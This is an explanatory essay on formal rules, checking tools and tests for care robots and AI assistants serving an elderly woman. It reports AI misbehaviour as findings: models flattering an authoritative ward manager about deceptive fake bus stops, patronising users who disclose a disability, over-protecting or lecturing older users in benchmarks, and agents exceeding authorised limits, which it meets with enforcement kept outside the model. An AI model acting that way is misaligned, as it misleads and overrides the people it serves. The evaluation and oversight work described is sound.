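A care worker could immediately follow the instruction "If she leaves the tablet, don't ask about it again this evening", but for software, someone must also specify what counts as leaving it, when the evening ends and what would justify asking again. SLEEC rules express such instructions precisely. SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", the kinds of norms from which people derive the rules. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless". The "unless" clause is a *defeater*, which cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require.

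### From a principle to a rule

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for writing these rules, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) made the procedure part of a longer process that ends with a decision on whether to deploy the machine.

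The people writing the rules start by listing what the robot can detect and do. The dressing robot has cameras, voice recognition, a link to a support team and control of the curtains, and its user wears a watch that detects falls. The list limits which rules are useful, because a robot that can't read facial expressions can't follow a rule about them. It also reveals privacy problems, since a camera that can spot a fall can also film someone undressed.

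Townsend and colleagues next choose principles, starting with seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping promises, doing no harm and acting justly. They add others, such as autonomy and privacy, from law, professional codes and cultural sources. They do not rank the principles in advance because they think each one's importance depends on the setting.

A robot can't directly sense a principle such as autonomy, so each principle needs an observable stand-in, which Townsend and colleagues call a proxy. Their proxy for autonomy is consent or *assent*, a sign of agreement that falls short of informed consent. The robot can detect assent through voice recognition or a touch screen.

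The writers can then draft a simple rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. They look for situations where following it would violate one of the principles. The user might be undressed, so they add a defeater under which the robot refuses and explains why. But the refusal might upset her badly, so they add another, under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues record the effect of each change. The first defeater improves privacy and explanation but reduces autonomy and may harm her psychologically, and the second gives up privacy to prevent that harm. The writers stop when another round would not increase their confidence in the rule.

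This work sometimes shows that the robot lacks an ability it needs. Calinescu and colleagues describe a robot that announces mealtimes. To avoid interrupting its user, it also needed a way to tell whether she was busy and to remind her later.

### The language of the rules

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the rules a fixed syntax, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Their version of the curtain rule is:

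```
when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
  unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds
  unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
```

Names that start with a capital letter are *events*, which happen at a particular moment, and those that start with a lowercase letter are *measures*, which the robot can check whenever it needs to.

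| Word | What it does |
|---|---|
| when | Names the event that triggers the rule; "and" can add a condition |
| then | Names the required response |
| within | Sets a deadline for the response |
| unless | Adds a defeater, with or without a response of its own |
| otherwise | Says what to do if the deadline passes without the response |
| not | Forbids an event for a stated time, since a ban without a limit would be permanent |

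If several defeaters apply, the last one takes precedence. A user who is both undressed and highly distressed therefore gets her curtains opened. The order has to be explicit because everyday "unless" is ambiguous. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that earlier formal versions of this rule treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which leads to inconsistencies once a rule has two exceptions.

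The curtain rule has precise syntax, but it may not serve the woman who asks for the curtains to be opened. It protects her own privacy, and she may not care who sees her. While she is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only if she is distressed, so she learns that she has to get upset. With a milder defeater, the robot would tell her that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants the curtains open. She might have forgotten, and if she hasn't, the robot should leave the decision to her.

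### A fall and a smoke alarm

Rules can also conflict with each other even when each seems reasonable. Calinescu and colleagues show this with ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), a research project that built a prototype home robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It has wheels and an arm, helps its user to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The researchers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of the robot's rules, in plain words, are:

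- R2: once the smoke alarm goes off, the robot has 2 minutes to call emergency support.
- R3: once the robot detects someone on the floor, it has 4 minutes to call. If the user does not assent, a defeater forbids the call for 4 minutes instead.

R3 tests for assent with a measure called humanAssents.

Suppose she falls while the water is heating and says she doesn't want anyone called. A minute later, a burning pan sets off the smoke alarm.

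| Minutes after the fall | What happens | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She falls and does not assent | Does not apply yet | Forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids it |
| 3 | The deadline arrives | The robot has broken the rule if it has not called | Still forbids it |
| 4 | The ban ends | The call is a minute late | Allows a call |

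Whatever the robot does, it breaks one of the rules. These times are from the table of rules in the paper by Calinescu and colleagues, although the ban lasts three minutes in the paper's text.

More generally, suppose the ban lasts *b* minutes and the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall. The robot has to call by minute *s* + 2 but may not call before minute *b*, so the rules clash if

*s* + 2 < *b*

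With a four-minute ban, any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes a clash. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. In the example, the ban then ends just as the alarm sounds, and the robot has two minutes to call. An alarm at or after the time of the fall can no longer cause a clash, because the call is never due before minute 2.

But the alarm may also sound first. Suppose she falls 90 seconds after the alarm, and the robot has not yet called. Then *s* is −1.5, so the call is due half a minute after the fall, while the ban lasts a full minute. The robot could have avoided the problem by calling as soon as the alarm sounded, but Getir Yaman and colleagues still count such cases as conflicts. In one of their examples, a drone must return to base within a minute of a low-battery warning, but if an alarm sounds 13 seconds after the warning, the drone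 must not return for five minutes. Their tool reports this as a conflict.

Changing what the ban covers would be better. The ALMI rules use the same event, CallEmergencySupport, for a fall and for a fire, so if someone refuses an ambulance for a bruised hip, the ban also blocks a call to the fire brigade, which she has not refused. If the robot has a separate event for each call, her refusal can block the ambulance call without blocking the fire call, however long the ban lasts.

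### What the checking tools find

Two tools search for such problems automatically. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, which compares rules in pairs. It works through the possible sequences of events one time unit at a time. It reports a *conflict* if a sequence reaches a point where the two rules together leave the robot no permitted next step. It reports *redundancy* if every way of obeying one rule also obeys the other.

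The full set of ALMI rules contains a redundant rule. According to Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, the robot originally had five minutes to call after a smoke alarm, and the rule writers later added a two-minute version. A call within two minutes is also within five, so the older rule no longer has any effect. But a designer who finds only the older rule and changes its deadline to three minutes may think the robot now has three minutes to call, when it still has two.

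LEGOS-SLEEC (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) checks all the rules together. Besides conflicts and redundancy, it looks for two problems that depend on what people want from the robot. People list their *concerns*, which must not happen, and their *purposes*, which must remain possible. The rules are *insufficient* if a concern could still happen when the robot obeys all of them. They are *over-restrictive* if the robot cannot achieve some purpose without breaking a rule.

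The two-minute smoke rule came from a check for insufficiency, which showed that the five-minute rule didn't address the concern that two minutes might pass after an alarm without a call.

Calinescu and colleagues used a check for over-restrictiveness to find a second fault in R3. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person may urgently need an ambulance. The ban in their table expires after four minutes, and the robot may then call, but R3 never requires it to. Their conclusion that the robot can never call for an unresponsive person is therefore too strong. Their revised rule, R3′, includes the shorter ban and a new measure, userResponsive. The robot still has four minutes to call after a fall, and it must hold off for one minute only if the person is responsive and has not assented.

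The robot now needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response. A programmer could easily bring back the original fault, though, by following a later passage in the same paper, which describes the revised rule as preventing a call unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority.

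### What the tools found in practice, and what they missed

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their method on 21 rules for the dressing robot. Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology had written 14 of them, and the researchers added seven to try out other parts of the language. The tool found three conflicts and six redundancies, and the experts agreed that all were real. After corrections, 16 rules remained. The conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's abilities, not because they disagreed morally.

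The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of rules, but rules that share no events can't conflict, so only 49 of the 210 possible pairs needed checking. The checks took less than 40 minutes with the original deadlines, but when all the deadlines were eight times longer, the check for redundancy did not finish within six hours.

With an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC, eight professionals wrote 233 rules for various systems and found 40 problems. Kolyakov and colleagues report that users struggled with its explanations. The tool's report on the clash between the fall and the smoke alarm listed 15 measures, only three of which mattered. The new version shows just those three. Four people tested it, and all were faster with it than with the old version, though they used the two versions on different cases.

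Neither tool can tell whether a rule means what its writers intended. The dressing robot has its own rule for falls:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minute
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent unless there is an emergency. But the rule's last defeater has no response of its own, and in this language such a defeater cancels the whole rule. The rule as written therefore does not require the robot to call for help in an emergency. Adding "then SupportCalled within 1 minute" to the last line would fix this. The mistake is neither a conflict nor a redundancy, so SLEEC-TK is unlikely to report it.

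LEGOS-SLEEC could find this kind of mistake only if somebody had listed the right concern. A correction to the ALMI fall rule in the Normative Requirements Repository shows how easily people can miss one. Under the correction, the robot asks whether to call for help and may not contact the emergency services or a caregiver without the person's assent. But no rule requires it to call if the person says yes. The writers had also deleted the only concern about failing to call after a fall, because they judged it spurious, and the listed purposes require only that a call remain possible. The robot could therefore do nothing after a "yes" without breaking any rule or triggering a listed concern.

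### Refusal, silence and unconsciousness

These problems with the fall rule come partly from using "not humanAssents" to represent autonomy. This condition is true whenever the robot has not received a yes, so it covers a woman who clearly refuses, one who doesn't answer and one who is unconscious. Only the woman who refuses has made a decision that the robot could respect.

| What happens after the fall | R3 | R3′ | What she probably needs |
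|---|---|---|---|
| She says, "No, don't call anyone" | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute | Time, and another offer of help soon |
| She says, "What?" or groans | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute | Somebody who can talk to her |
| She is silent but moving | No call for 4 minutes | A call within 4 minutes | Somebody who can talk to her |
| She is silent and still | No call for 4 minutes | A call within 4 minutes | An ambulance as soon as possible |

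R3′ is a clear improvement, but it still treats a confused reply as a refusal, because the person is responsive and has not said yes. It also gives the robot the same four minutes whether she is silent but moving or lying completely still. After she refuses, the robot must not call for a minute, and from then on it may call but never has to. If she can't get up, she could lie there all night without the robot breaking the rule.

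A better rule would look for a no instead of the absence of a yes. The assistant would then call somebody by default, and only a clear refusal would stop it. Uncertain cases such as a groan, a muffled word or a faulty microphone would also lead to a call. For the 81-year-old woman's assistant, the rules might be:

```
F1  when HumanOnFloor then AskIfHelpWanted within 10 seconds
F2  when AnswerDue then CallMonitoringCentre within 1 minute
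      unless ((not answered) and (not moving)) then CallAmbulance within 1 minute
      unless refusesHelp then AskAgain within 5 minutes
F3  when AnswerDue and refusesDaughter then not CallDaughter within 6 hours
F4  when TenMinutesOnFloor then CallMonitoringCentre within 1 minute
```

AnswerDue is a timer that goes off 30 seconds after each question. Moving comes from the radar, which would have to be sensitive enough to detect small movements. RefusesHelp is true only if she has turned down help in reply to the latest question. The times are invented, and a clinician would need to check them.

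In the fall episode, she says she is all right and nobody should wake her daughter. If "I'm all right" counts as turning down help, F2 requires the assistant to ask again within five minutes. It could ask whether she can get up and whether she wants to talk to someone at the monitoring centre. F3 prohibits it from calling her daughter for the rest of the night. If she doesn't answer when asked again, her earlier refusal no longer applies, and F2 requires the assistant to call the monitoring centre if she is moving or an ambulance if she isn't.

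After ten minutes she is still on the floor, so F4 requires the assistant to call the monitoring centre. She has not ruled this out. If she had, F4 would override her refusal, and her assistant's designers should tell her so before she falls. The case for overriding her is that ten minutes on the floor suggests she can't get up, whatever she said at first. The person at the centre can talk to her and find out. If she is sitting there looking for an earring, the call will have caused her some annoyance.

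The rules treat each of her refusals separately. The assistant can still call the fire brigade if she turns down help for herself, or an ambulance if she asks it not to wake her daughter. If her family later adds a rule that the assistant must call her daughter when the monitoring centre doesn't answer, SLEEC-TK should report a conflict with F3. The family could remove the conflict by deleting either rule, but only she can tell them whether she would rather have her daughter woken or an ambulance sent.

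### What rules cannot settle

Nobody can list every exception to a rule in advance. Townsend and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and add that a rule with every possible exception would be too long to use. In one of their examples, the dressing robot closes the curtains before it dresses someone, unless the home is on the third floor or higher. This rule fails if a taller building goes up across the street. The rule's writers could add an exception for tall buildings, but other cases would turn up. A care assistant therefore needs a sensible response when no exception fits, such as asking the person or passing the question to a human. If the people involved can't agree on workable rules, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project, and regard this as a good outcome.

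The rules also depend on sensors, and the checks assume that those sensors work. In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, a measure always returns an answer immediately, but they acknowledge that a robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Suppose the woman is unconscious and the assistant mistakes a voice on the television for hers saying "no thanks". Under F1 and F2, it should have called an ambulance within 1 minute 40 seconds of detecting the fall. Instead it may wait until 5 minutes 40 seconds to ask again, then take another 30 seconds to wait for an answer and another minute to call, so the call could come five and a half minutes late. Asking again after one minute would reduce the delay but would pester people who really had refused. Designers can't use SLEEC-TK or LEGOS-SLEEC to choose between these errors, and they need to know how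 often each one happens.

How long an answer stays valid is also a matter of judgement. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors many times a second. Under F2, a refusal of help is valid for at most a few minutes, because her condition can change quickly after a fall. Her wish not to have her daughter woken can reasonably stay valid all night.

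Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, advocacy groups and members of the public to help lawyers and engineers write the rules. They think this gives the rules legitimacy, though they warn that discussion may reveal deeper disagreements than expected. In practice, professionals have done most of the writing. None of the five experts who wrote rules for the dressing robot took part as someone who needs help with dressing, and the eight people who tested the early version of LEGOS-SLEEC also took part as professionals. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports nine case studies in which one or two technical specialists worked with one to four people from other fields. A group that small can easily miss a concern that would be obvious to someone who has fallen and spent the night on the floor.

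The woman can help set the rules without learning the syntax. The language of Getir Yaman and colleagues lets designers leave some values open until installation, including values that reflect the user's preferences. The ten minutes in F4 could be one of them. Designers may also be able to change the rules later. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for adding and removing rules. Somebody could describe the fall to her and ask what she would want to happen. She might say that ten minutes is too long, or that the assistant should call the neighbour with the key first.

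## Checking the assistant before and during use

If the designers take the 81-year-old woman's advice, the assistant will ring the neighbour who has her key once she has been on the floor for five minutes. The designers still have to check whether the assistant makes the call, whether ringing the neighbour is right, and whether the woman ends up better off. The assistant could ring every time but wake a neighbour who is too frail to lift her. Or the rule could be sensible, but the woman might unplug the speaker because the assistant rings the neighbour whenever she does her stretches.

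| Question | Evidence that can answer it | For the fall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant follow its rules? | Tests that compare its acts with what the rules require | Simulated falls, with a count of the calls it makes on time |
| Are the rules right? | An argument that others can challenge, and scenarios judged by the people affected | The woman, the neighbour and a clinician go through possible falls |
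| Do people fare better with it? | Measurements in homes, compared with similar people who do without it | Time on the floor, needless calls, decisions she still makes |

### Enforcing rules while a robot works

Tools that look for conflicts check the rules before anyone installs them, but they can't make a robot obey. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a program for that job, called SLEEC@run.time. It runs alongside the robot's own control software and repeats four steps:

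1. It monitors the robot's sensors and turns their readings into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising".
2. It analyses these conditions with an executable model of the rules, to find out which rules apply.
3. It plans a response by listing the acts that those rules require, with any delay or deadline.
4. It corrects the robot's behaviour by turning the list into tasks, which the control software carries out ahead of anything it had planned.

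The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it would guide patients with diabetes through exercise and meals.

| Situation | What the robot does | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training is about to start | Greets the patient in their language and starts | Closes the door for a patient who cares about privacy; asks to keep it open if the room is too warm |
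| The patient agrees to an open door | Greets the patient and starts | None |
| The patient refuses and the room is too warm | Closes the door and alerts a nurse | None |
| The patient is not exercising | Shows the next exercise after a minute | Encourages after too few repetitions; if it has already done so, asks what the patient wants; if the exercises caused physical problems, suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
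| The patient complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourages | Does nothing if the patient prefers silence |
| Somebody asks for the patient's data | Shares them | Refuses and explains if the patient has not consented or the person has no authority |
| The patient asks for food between meals | Explains why not | Gives an approved snack and informs a nurse if glucose is low |
| The patient is not ready for a meal | Gives a reminder | Gently wakes a sleeping patient; lets a patient in REM (dreaming) sleep rest and informs a nurse; alerts a nurse if there is a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) |
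| The patient is ready for a meal | Delivers it | Explains the diet to a patient who wants something else; brings an approved alternative if the training results allow it or the patient is very distressed |

To test the program, the researchers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions. A small wheeled robot supplied these values in place of real sensor readings. The program ran on a separate computer and chose the required acts in all 750 cases. The robot received its instructions after 76 milliseconds on average, and within 93 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. With larger, artificial sets of rules, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Rule sets of realistic size took only a few milliseconds to evaluate.

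The researchers also connected the program to ARI, a real humanoid robot, but demonstrated only the rule for a patient who is not exercising. ARI showed an exercise and asked the user how to go on. The prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it did not wait the minute that the rule prescribes. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together but gives no success rate for a real robot. The inability to handle time limits would matter a great deal for the woman's fall rules, nearly all of which contain a deadline.

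### How a correct run can produce the wrong act

The expected answers in the 750 cases came from the rules, so the test could not expose errors in the rules. The mealtime rule seems to have one. In the published code, an exception counts only if every exception listed before it also applies. The robot therefore alerts a nurse about hypoglycaemia only if the patient is asleep and in REM sleep. A patient who is awake, at risk of hypoglycaemia and not ready to eat gets a reminder, and this would count as correct in the test.

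De Sanctis and colleagues defend the same ordering in the exercise rule, where they want the robot to try encouragement before interrupting a session. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software. That reasoning doesn't apply to meals, because REM sleep is not a milder stage of hypoglycaemia.

The ordering also changes a rule's meaning when the rule moves from one tool to another. In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last exception that applies takes precedence. The woman's rule F2 relies on this. Its first exception covers silence without movement, and its second makes the assistant ask again after a refusal. In SLEEC@run.time's code, the second exception could never take effect, because a woman who has refused help has not been silent, so the assistant would call the monitoring centre each time she said no.

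Testers can find such faults by trying every combination of conditions. A rule with one trigger and three exceptions has only 16 combinations, so a clinician and the woman could go through them all and say what should happen in each before looking at the rule.

### Keeping some limits outside the language model

Designers could write "never message her daughter at night" into a language model's instructions. The model would usually comply, but its output can vary from run to run, and a long conversation or a pleading message from the daughter may change it. In 2026, AI developers reported several cases of agents exceeding what people had authorised. A separate program that controls the messaging account and checks every message against the rule would block a night-time message to the daughter, whatever text the model produced.

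This works only if the model has no other way to send a message, such as a browser or a second account. SLEEC@run.time passes its tasks to the robot's own control software and depends on that software to carry them out. To enforce a strict limit, designers would need to place the check between that software and the equipment.

The check also needs reliable information. If the language model decides whether she has refused to have her daughter woken, a misheard sentence can still lead to a call. It helps to store her refusal as soon as she gives it, and to let only her, or someone she has named, remove it. Some limits are hard to state in this form. A simple program can't detect that an assistant is wearing somebody down, but it can block a third question about the same tablet in one evening.

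### The ethics assurance case for Dora

Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, but no patients did. The rules include refusing food to an adult between meals, which De Sanctis and colleagues themselves mark as harming autonomy and dignity. An *assurance case* is a way to set out the argument over whether that harm is acceptable. It breaks the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

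*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) begins such a case for Dora, a voice agent that telephones patients, mostly after cataract surgery, and refers those with worrying symptoms to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it. The top claim is that nobody affected by Dora could reasonably object to its use for this purpose in this setting. A supporting claim is that patients, clinicians, hospitals and the company behind Dora share the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fairly. There are separate arguments about benefits, risks and autonomy, and another about whether the evidence is good enough. The autonomy argument contains five claims.

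| Claim about Dora | Finding for patients | Finding for clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| It does not unduly nudge people into behaviour they would not endorse | They may change how they speak during the call, some groups more than others | Unclear whether it affects how they read patient data |
| It does not deceive or misinform | No deception found | No deception found |
| It decides on facts that people would think relevant | Yes, it uses the relevant clinical features | Yes, for the same reason |
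| People can give informed consent | Limited, and implied by taking the call and staying on the line | Generally not, because the hospital decides |
| People can intervene | They can hang up | They can before the calls start, but less once Dora has its list |

The team did not expect to find risks to frontline clinicians, especially to their autonomy, and makes these risks one of its priorities for further evaluation. A clinician might take the blame for a system that she didn't choose and doesn't control. Running many calls at once also limits her ability to intervene, since she can't step into 80 calls simultaneously. Among other remedies, the team suggests letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and making clear who is responsible for what.

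The case depends heavily on the word "unduly". Kaas and colleagues suggest that Dora's limits on consent may be acceptable because patients in the health service can often opt out of a treatment pathway but not always opt in. Comparison with current practice favours any system used where people already have little choice. It gives a different answer in the woman's home, because she could pay a roofer without anyone's permission before the assistant arrived. A hold on her payment is a new constraint, and somebody has to justify it as one.

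These were interim results from four workshops among the authors, three of whom worked for Dora's maker. They planned to include patient representatives later. They also list people with cognitive impairment among those unsuitable for a Dora call, so the findings can't simply be applied to her, though the method can. For example, a claim that she can cancel a payment hold would need evidence that she has done it alone on an afternoon when she was tired.

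### Scenario tests for conversation

No set of rules covers every sentence a language model may produce, so testers describe a situation, let the model respond and score what it does. They can also use a second model to play the person. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes a program that generates the speech and behaviour of someone at a chosen stage of dementia, in a chosen care setting, during everyday tasks. A tester could use such a program to produce a hundred different refusals to take a tablet.

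Somebody then has to decide what counts as a bad response. *LETGAMES* (2026), a paper on games for cognitive training, uses a list from the University of Hong Kong's safety guidelines. The list includes criticising or threatening the patient, arguing, repeating the same words when the patient can't follow, ignoring the patient, and stepping in before the patient has had time to respond. A reader can find most of these in a transcript. The study also measured how closely a language model's scores agreed with those of human experts, with 1 as perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.88 to 0.93 when a language model played the patient, but 0.75 to 0.82 when a human did. An automatic scorer that works well on simulated patients may therefore do worse with real ones.

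The scoring should also cover responses between obeying and refusing. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) objects that existing approaches treat the matter as a choice between safety and autonomy, and barely specify the options in between. In the roofer episode, an assistant could pay at once, explain the risk and then pay, suggest waiting until the morning, or refuse. A test that records only "paid" or "refused" would give the same score to an assistant that gave a useful warning before paying and one that paid without comment.

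Responses can also depend on who is asking. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four language models about the fake bus stops that some care homes install so that residents who try to leave will sit and wait. Whether this deception is acceptable depends on the individual resident. The five prompts ranged from a neutral question to a request from an experienced ward manager whose team already favoured the idea and who wanted help introducing it. Each model answered each prompt five times, and one of the four models, in a separate run, scored the answers on seven criteria, such as mentioning the deception and suggesting honest alternatives first.

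| Model | Average score, neutral question | Average score, ward manager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

The ward manager's prompt differs from the neutral one in authority, but it also asks for help with a plan rather than an assessment, which may explain some of the drop. Managers do ask for help with plans, though, and the resident's interest in an honest answer is the same either way. Kolb tested one scenario with 100 answers and no human scorers, so the ranking of the models means little. Testers could give a care assistant the same tablet refusal with instructions from the woman, her daughter and her doctor in turn, and see whether it presses her harder for some of them than for others.

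### Pairs that differ only in a diagnosis

A paired test gives the model the same request twice, with one detail changed. For example, a woman might give the same clear answers about the roofer in both versions, but only one version mentions her mild cognitive impairment. If the assistant treats her differently in that version, her diagnosis is affecting its response when it should not.

The largest such test here concerns explanations. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, put 500 academic questions to five language models, with and without a disclosed disability. They used 26 disclosures, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility", which gave 65,000 pairs of answers. None of the short disclosures asked for a simpler answer. The main score measures what the second answer has lost:

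score = 0.45*F* + 0.30*C* + 0.15*J* + 0.10*R*

where *F* is the loss of mathematical notation, *C* of technical content, *J* of specialist terms and *R* of connecting words such as "therefore". Each runs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.30 to 0.39. In one pair, a user who had first asked about screen-reader settings received an analogy with insurance where the other user received a full derivation.

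The interval excludes zero, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because each part of the score counts losses and ignores gains. Even two answers to an identical prompt would differ and so score above zero. The researchers generated one answer per condition, so they could not subtract this ordinary variation. Reading level, which could have risen or fallen, fell from 12.7 to 11.8 school grades on average. Human raters preferred the answer without the disclosure in 82 per cent of comparisons. The models probably did simplify, but by less than the main score indicates.

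The study's cognitive conditions were autism, ADHD, dyslexia, intellectual disability and similar diagnoses, with no mention of dementia. Responses to prompts about these conditions were slightly more patronising than responses to prompts about sensory and physical disabilities, but did not reliably lose further content. This comparison is doubtful because some of the longer cognitive prompts mentioned a wish for plain or structured language.

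Other paired studies suggest that testers should look at tone as well as refusals. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that mentioning a disability barely changed how often models gave a definite answer. But in *AccessEval* (2025), answers to questions that mentioned a hearing impairment were over 67 per cent more negative in sentiment than answers to neutral questions. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), disclosing autism made advice sound more clinical, and several participants called it infantilising.

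Testers of the woman's assistant could run the roofer conversation 100 times with her diagnosis in the profile and 100 times without it. If the assistant suggested ringing her daughter in 45 runs with the diagnosis and 20 without, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 38, which chance is unlikely to explain. It would be more acceptable for the assistant to use shorter sentences when the profile includes the diagnosis, at least if she had asked for them.

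### What the benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. *ADRD-Bench* (2026) is a dementia benchmark made up of questions about the disease and about caregiving, 1,352 of them from older medical benchmarks. Answering them all correctly doesn't show that a model will avoid nagging the person it assists.

*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to older users. The researchers identified 50 types of risk from incident reports, earlier studies and 1,000 posts in an online forum on elder care, then gave ten models 500 risky requests, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A response counted as safe only if it mentioned the age-related risk and avoided enabling it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe responses 89.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2 per cent and GPT-4.1 mini 22.6 per cent. When the researchers asked directly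 whether a request was unsafe, most of the models identified the danger more often than they had responded safely to it, by up to 50 percentage points.

The scoring favours protection. A request counts as unsafe if it comes from an identifiable older adult, matches one of the risks and mentions no precautions. If an 81-year-old retired electrician asked which fitting to buy for a ceiling, a model could give a perfect technical answer and still fail for not mentioning his age. The ten models' scores also come only from requests labelled unsafe, so a model that lectured every older user would score well. Fan and colleagues intend their criteria to avoid needless refusals, but these scores can't show whether a model avoids them.

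*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring respect for a person's own decisions. It defines agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through action, and tests six behaviours with 500 simulated requests each. A language model grades each response, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The averages below cover 25 models.

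| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions when a request lacks vital information | 24.2% |
| Accepts the user's unusual values instead of steering towards conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation in what the user writes | 39.6% |
| Leaves important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helps the user learn without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to act as a partner, friend or professional | 33.0% |

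The test of unusual values comes closest to the case of the woman who would rather have a bucket than a mended roof. Its simulated users care about things like palindromes and must choose between these and, for example, money. Anthropic's models scored lowest on this test, at 25.1 per cent, although they scored highest for agency overall and led in *GrandGuard*. These results fit the suspicion that protecting people and accepting their values are separate skills, though the two benchmarks covered different sets of models.

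Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using their scores as a leaderboard or a target. Each test is a single exchange, so none can detect pressure that builds up over an evening. Human raters also disagreed a good deal about the answers. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both benchmarks. Neither benchmark directly measures how often an assistant overrules an older person who can decide for herself, which is the most important measure for a care assistant.

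### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose testers simulate 300 falls in which the woman stops answering, and the assistant calls for help every time. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1 per cent this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so about one such series in twenty would look perfect. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, solves

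(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1 per cent.

If an assistant never fails in testing, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of test runs. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent at that confidence, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If 10,000 homes each have one fall a year that requires the assistant to call for help, a failure rate of 1 per cent would leave 100 people a year without that call.

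The test cases must be independent, which is hard to achieve. Three hundred rewordings of one fall may all succeed for the same reason, and they do not test whether the assistant can handle a fall with the television on. The simulated falls must also resemble real ones. The 750 cases without a failure in SLEEC@run.time would put its failure rate below about 0.4 per cent, but only for conditions drawn at random in the same way, and patients' behaviour does not follow that pattern. Earlier results also become unreliable when the language model changes, so the tests have to be repeated after every update.

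### Measuring what happens in homes

Only use in real homes can show whether people fare better. Four measures would cover most of what matters to the woman.

| Measure | What to count | Out of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harms | Serious harms that the assistant could have averted but did not | All such harms, whoever discovered them | The assistant's own records leave out what it never detected |
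| Needless interventions | Interventions that she, or a reviewer who knows the facts, thinks unnecessary | All interventions of that kind | A reviewer chosen by her family may share its fears |
| Reversals | Interventions that she, or someone acting for her, cancels or undoes | All interventions that can be undone | The figure is low if she can't find out how |
| Decisions still made by the person | Decisions whose outcome she settled | All decisions that came up | She may stop trying to make some of them |

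Event logs don't show the harms an assistant missed, so finding them requires a second source, such as hospital records, bank statements or a monthly conversation with the person receiving care. Missed harms and needless calls should be reported together, because making a fall alarm more sensitive usually reduces missed harms but increases needless calls. A company that publishes only one of these measures can make almost any setting look good.

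The last measure needs a count from before she started using the assistant. Suppose she used to consider 50 purchases a month and settle 40 of them herself. A year later she considers 20 and settles all 20. The share she settles herself has risen from 80 to 100 per cent, but she makes half as many decisions as before, and somebody should ask her why.

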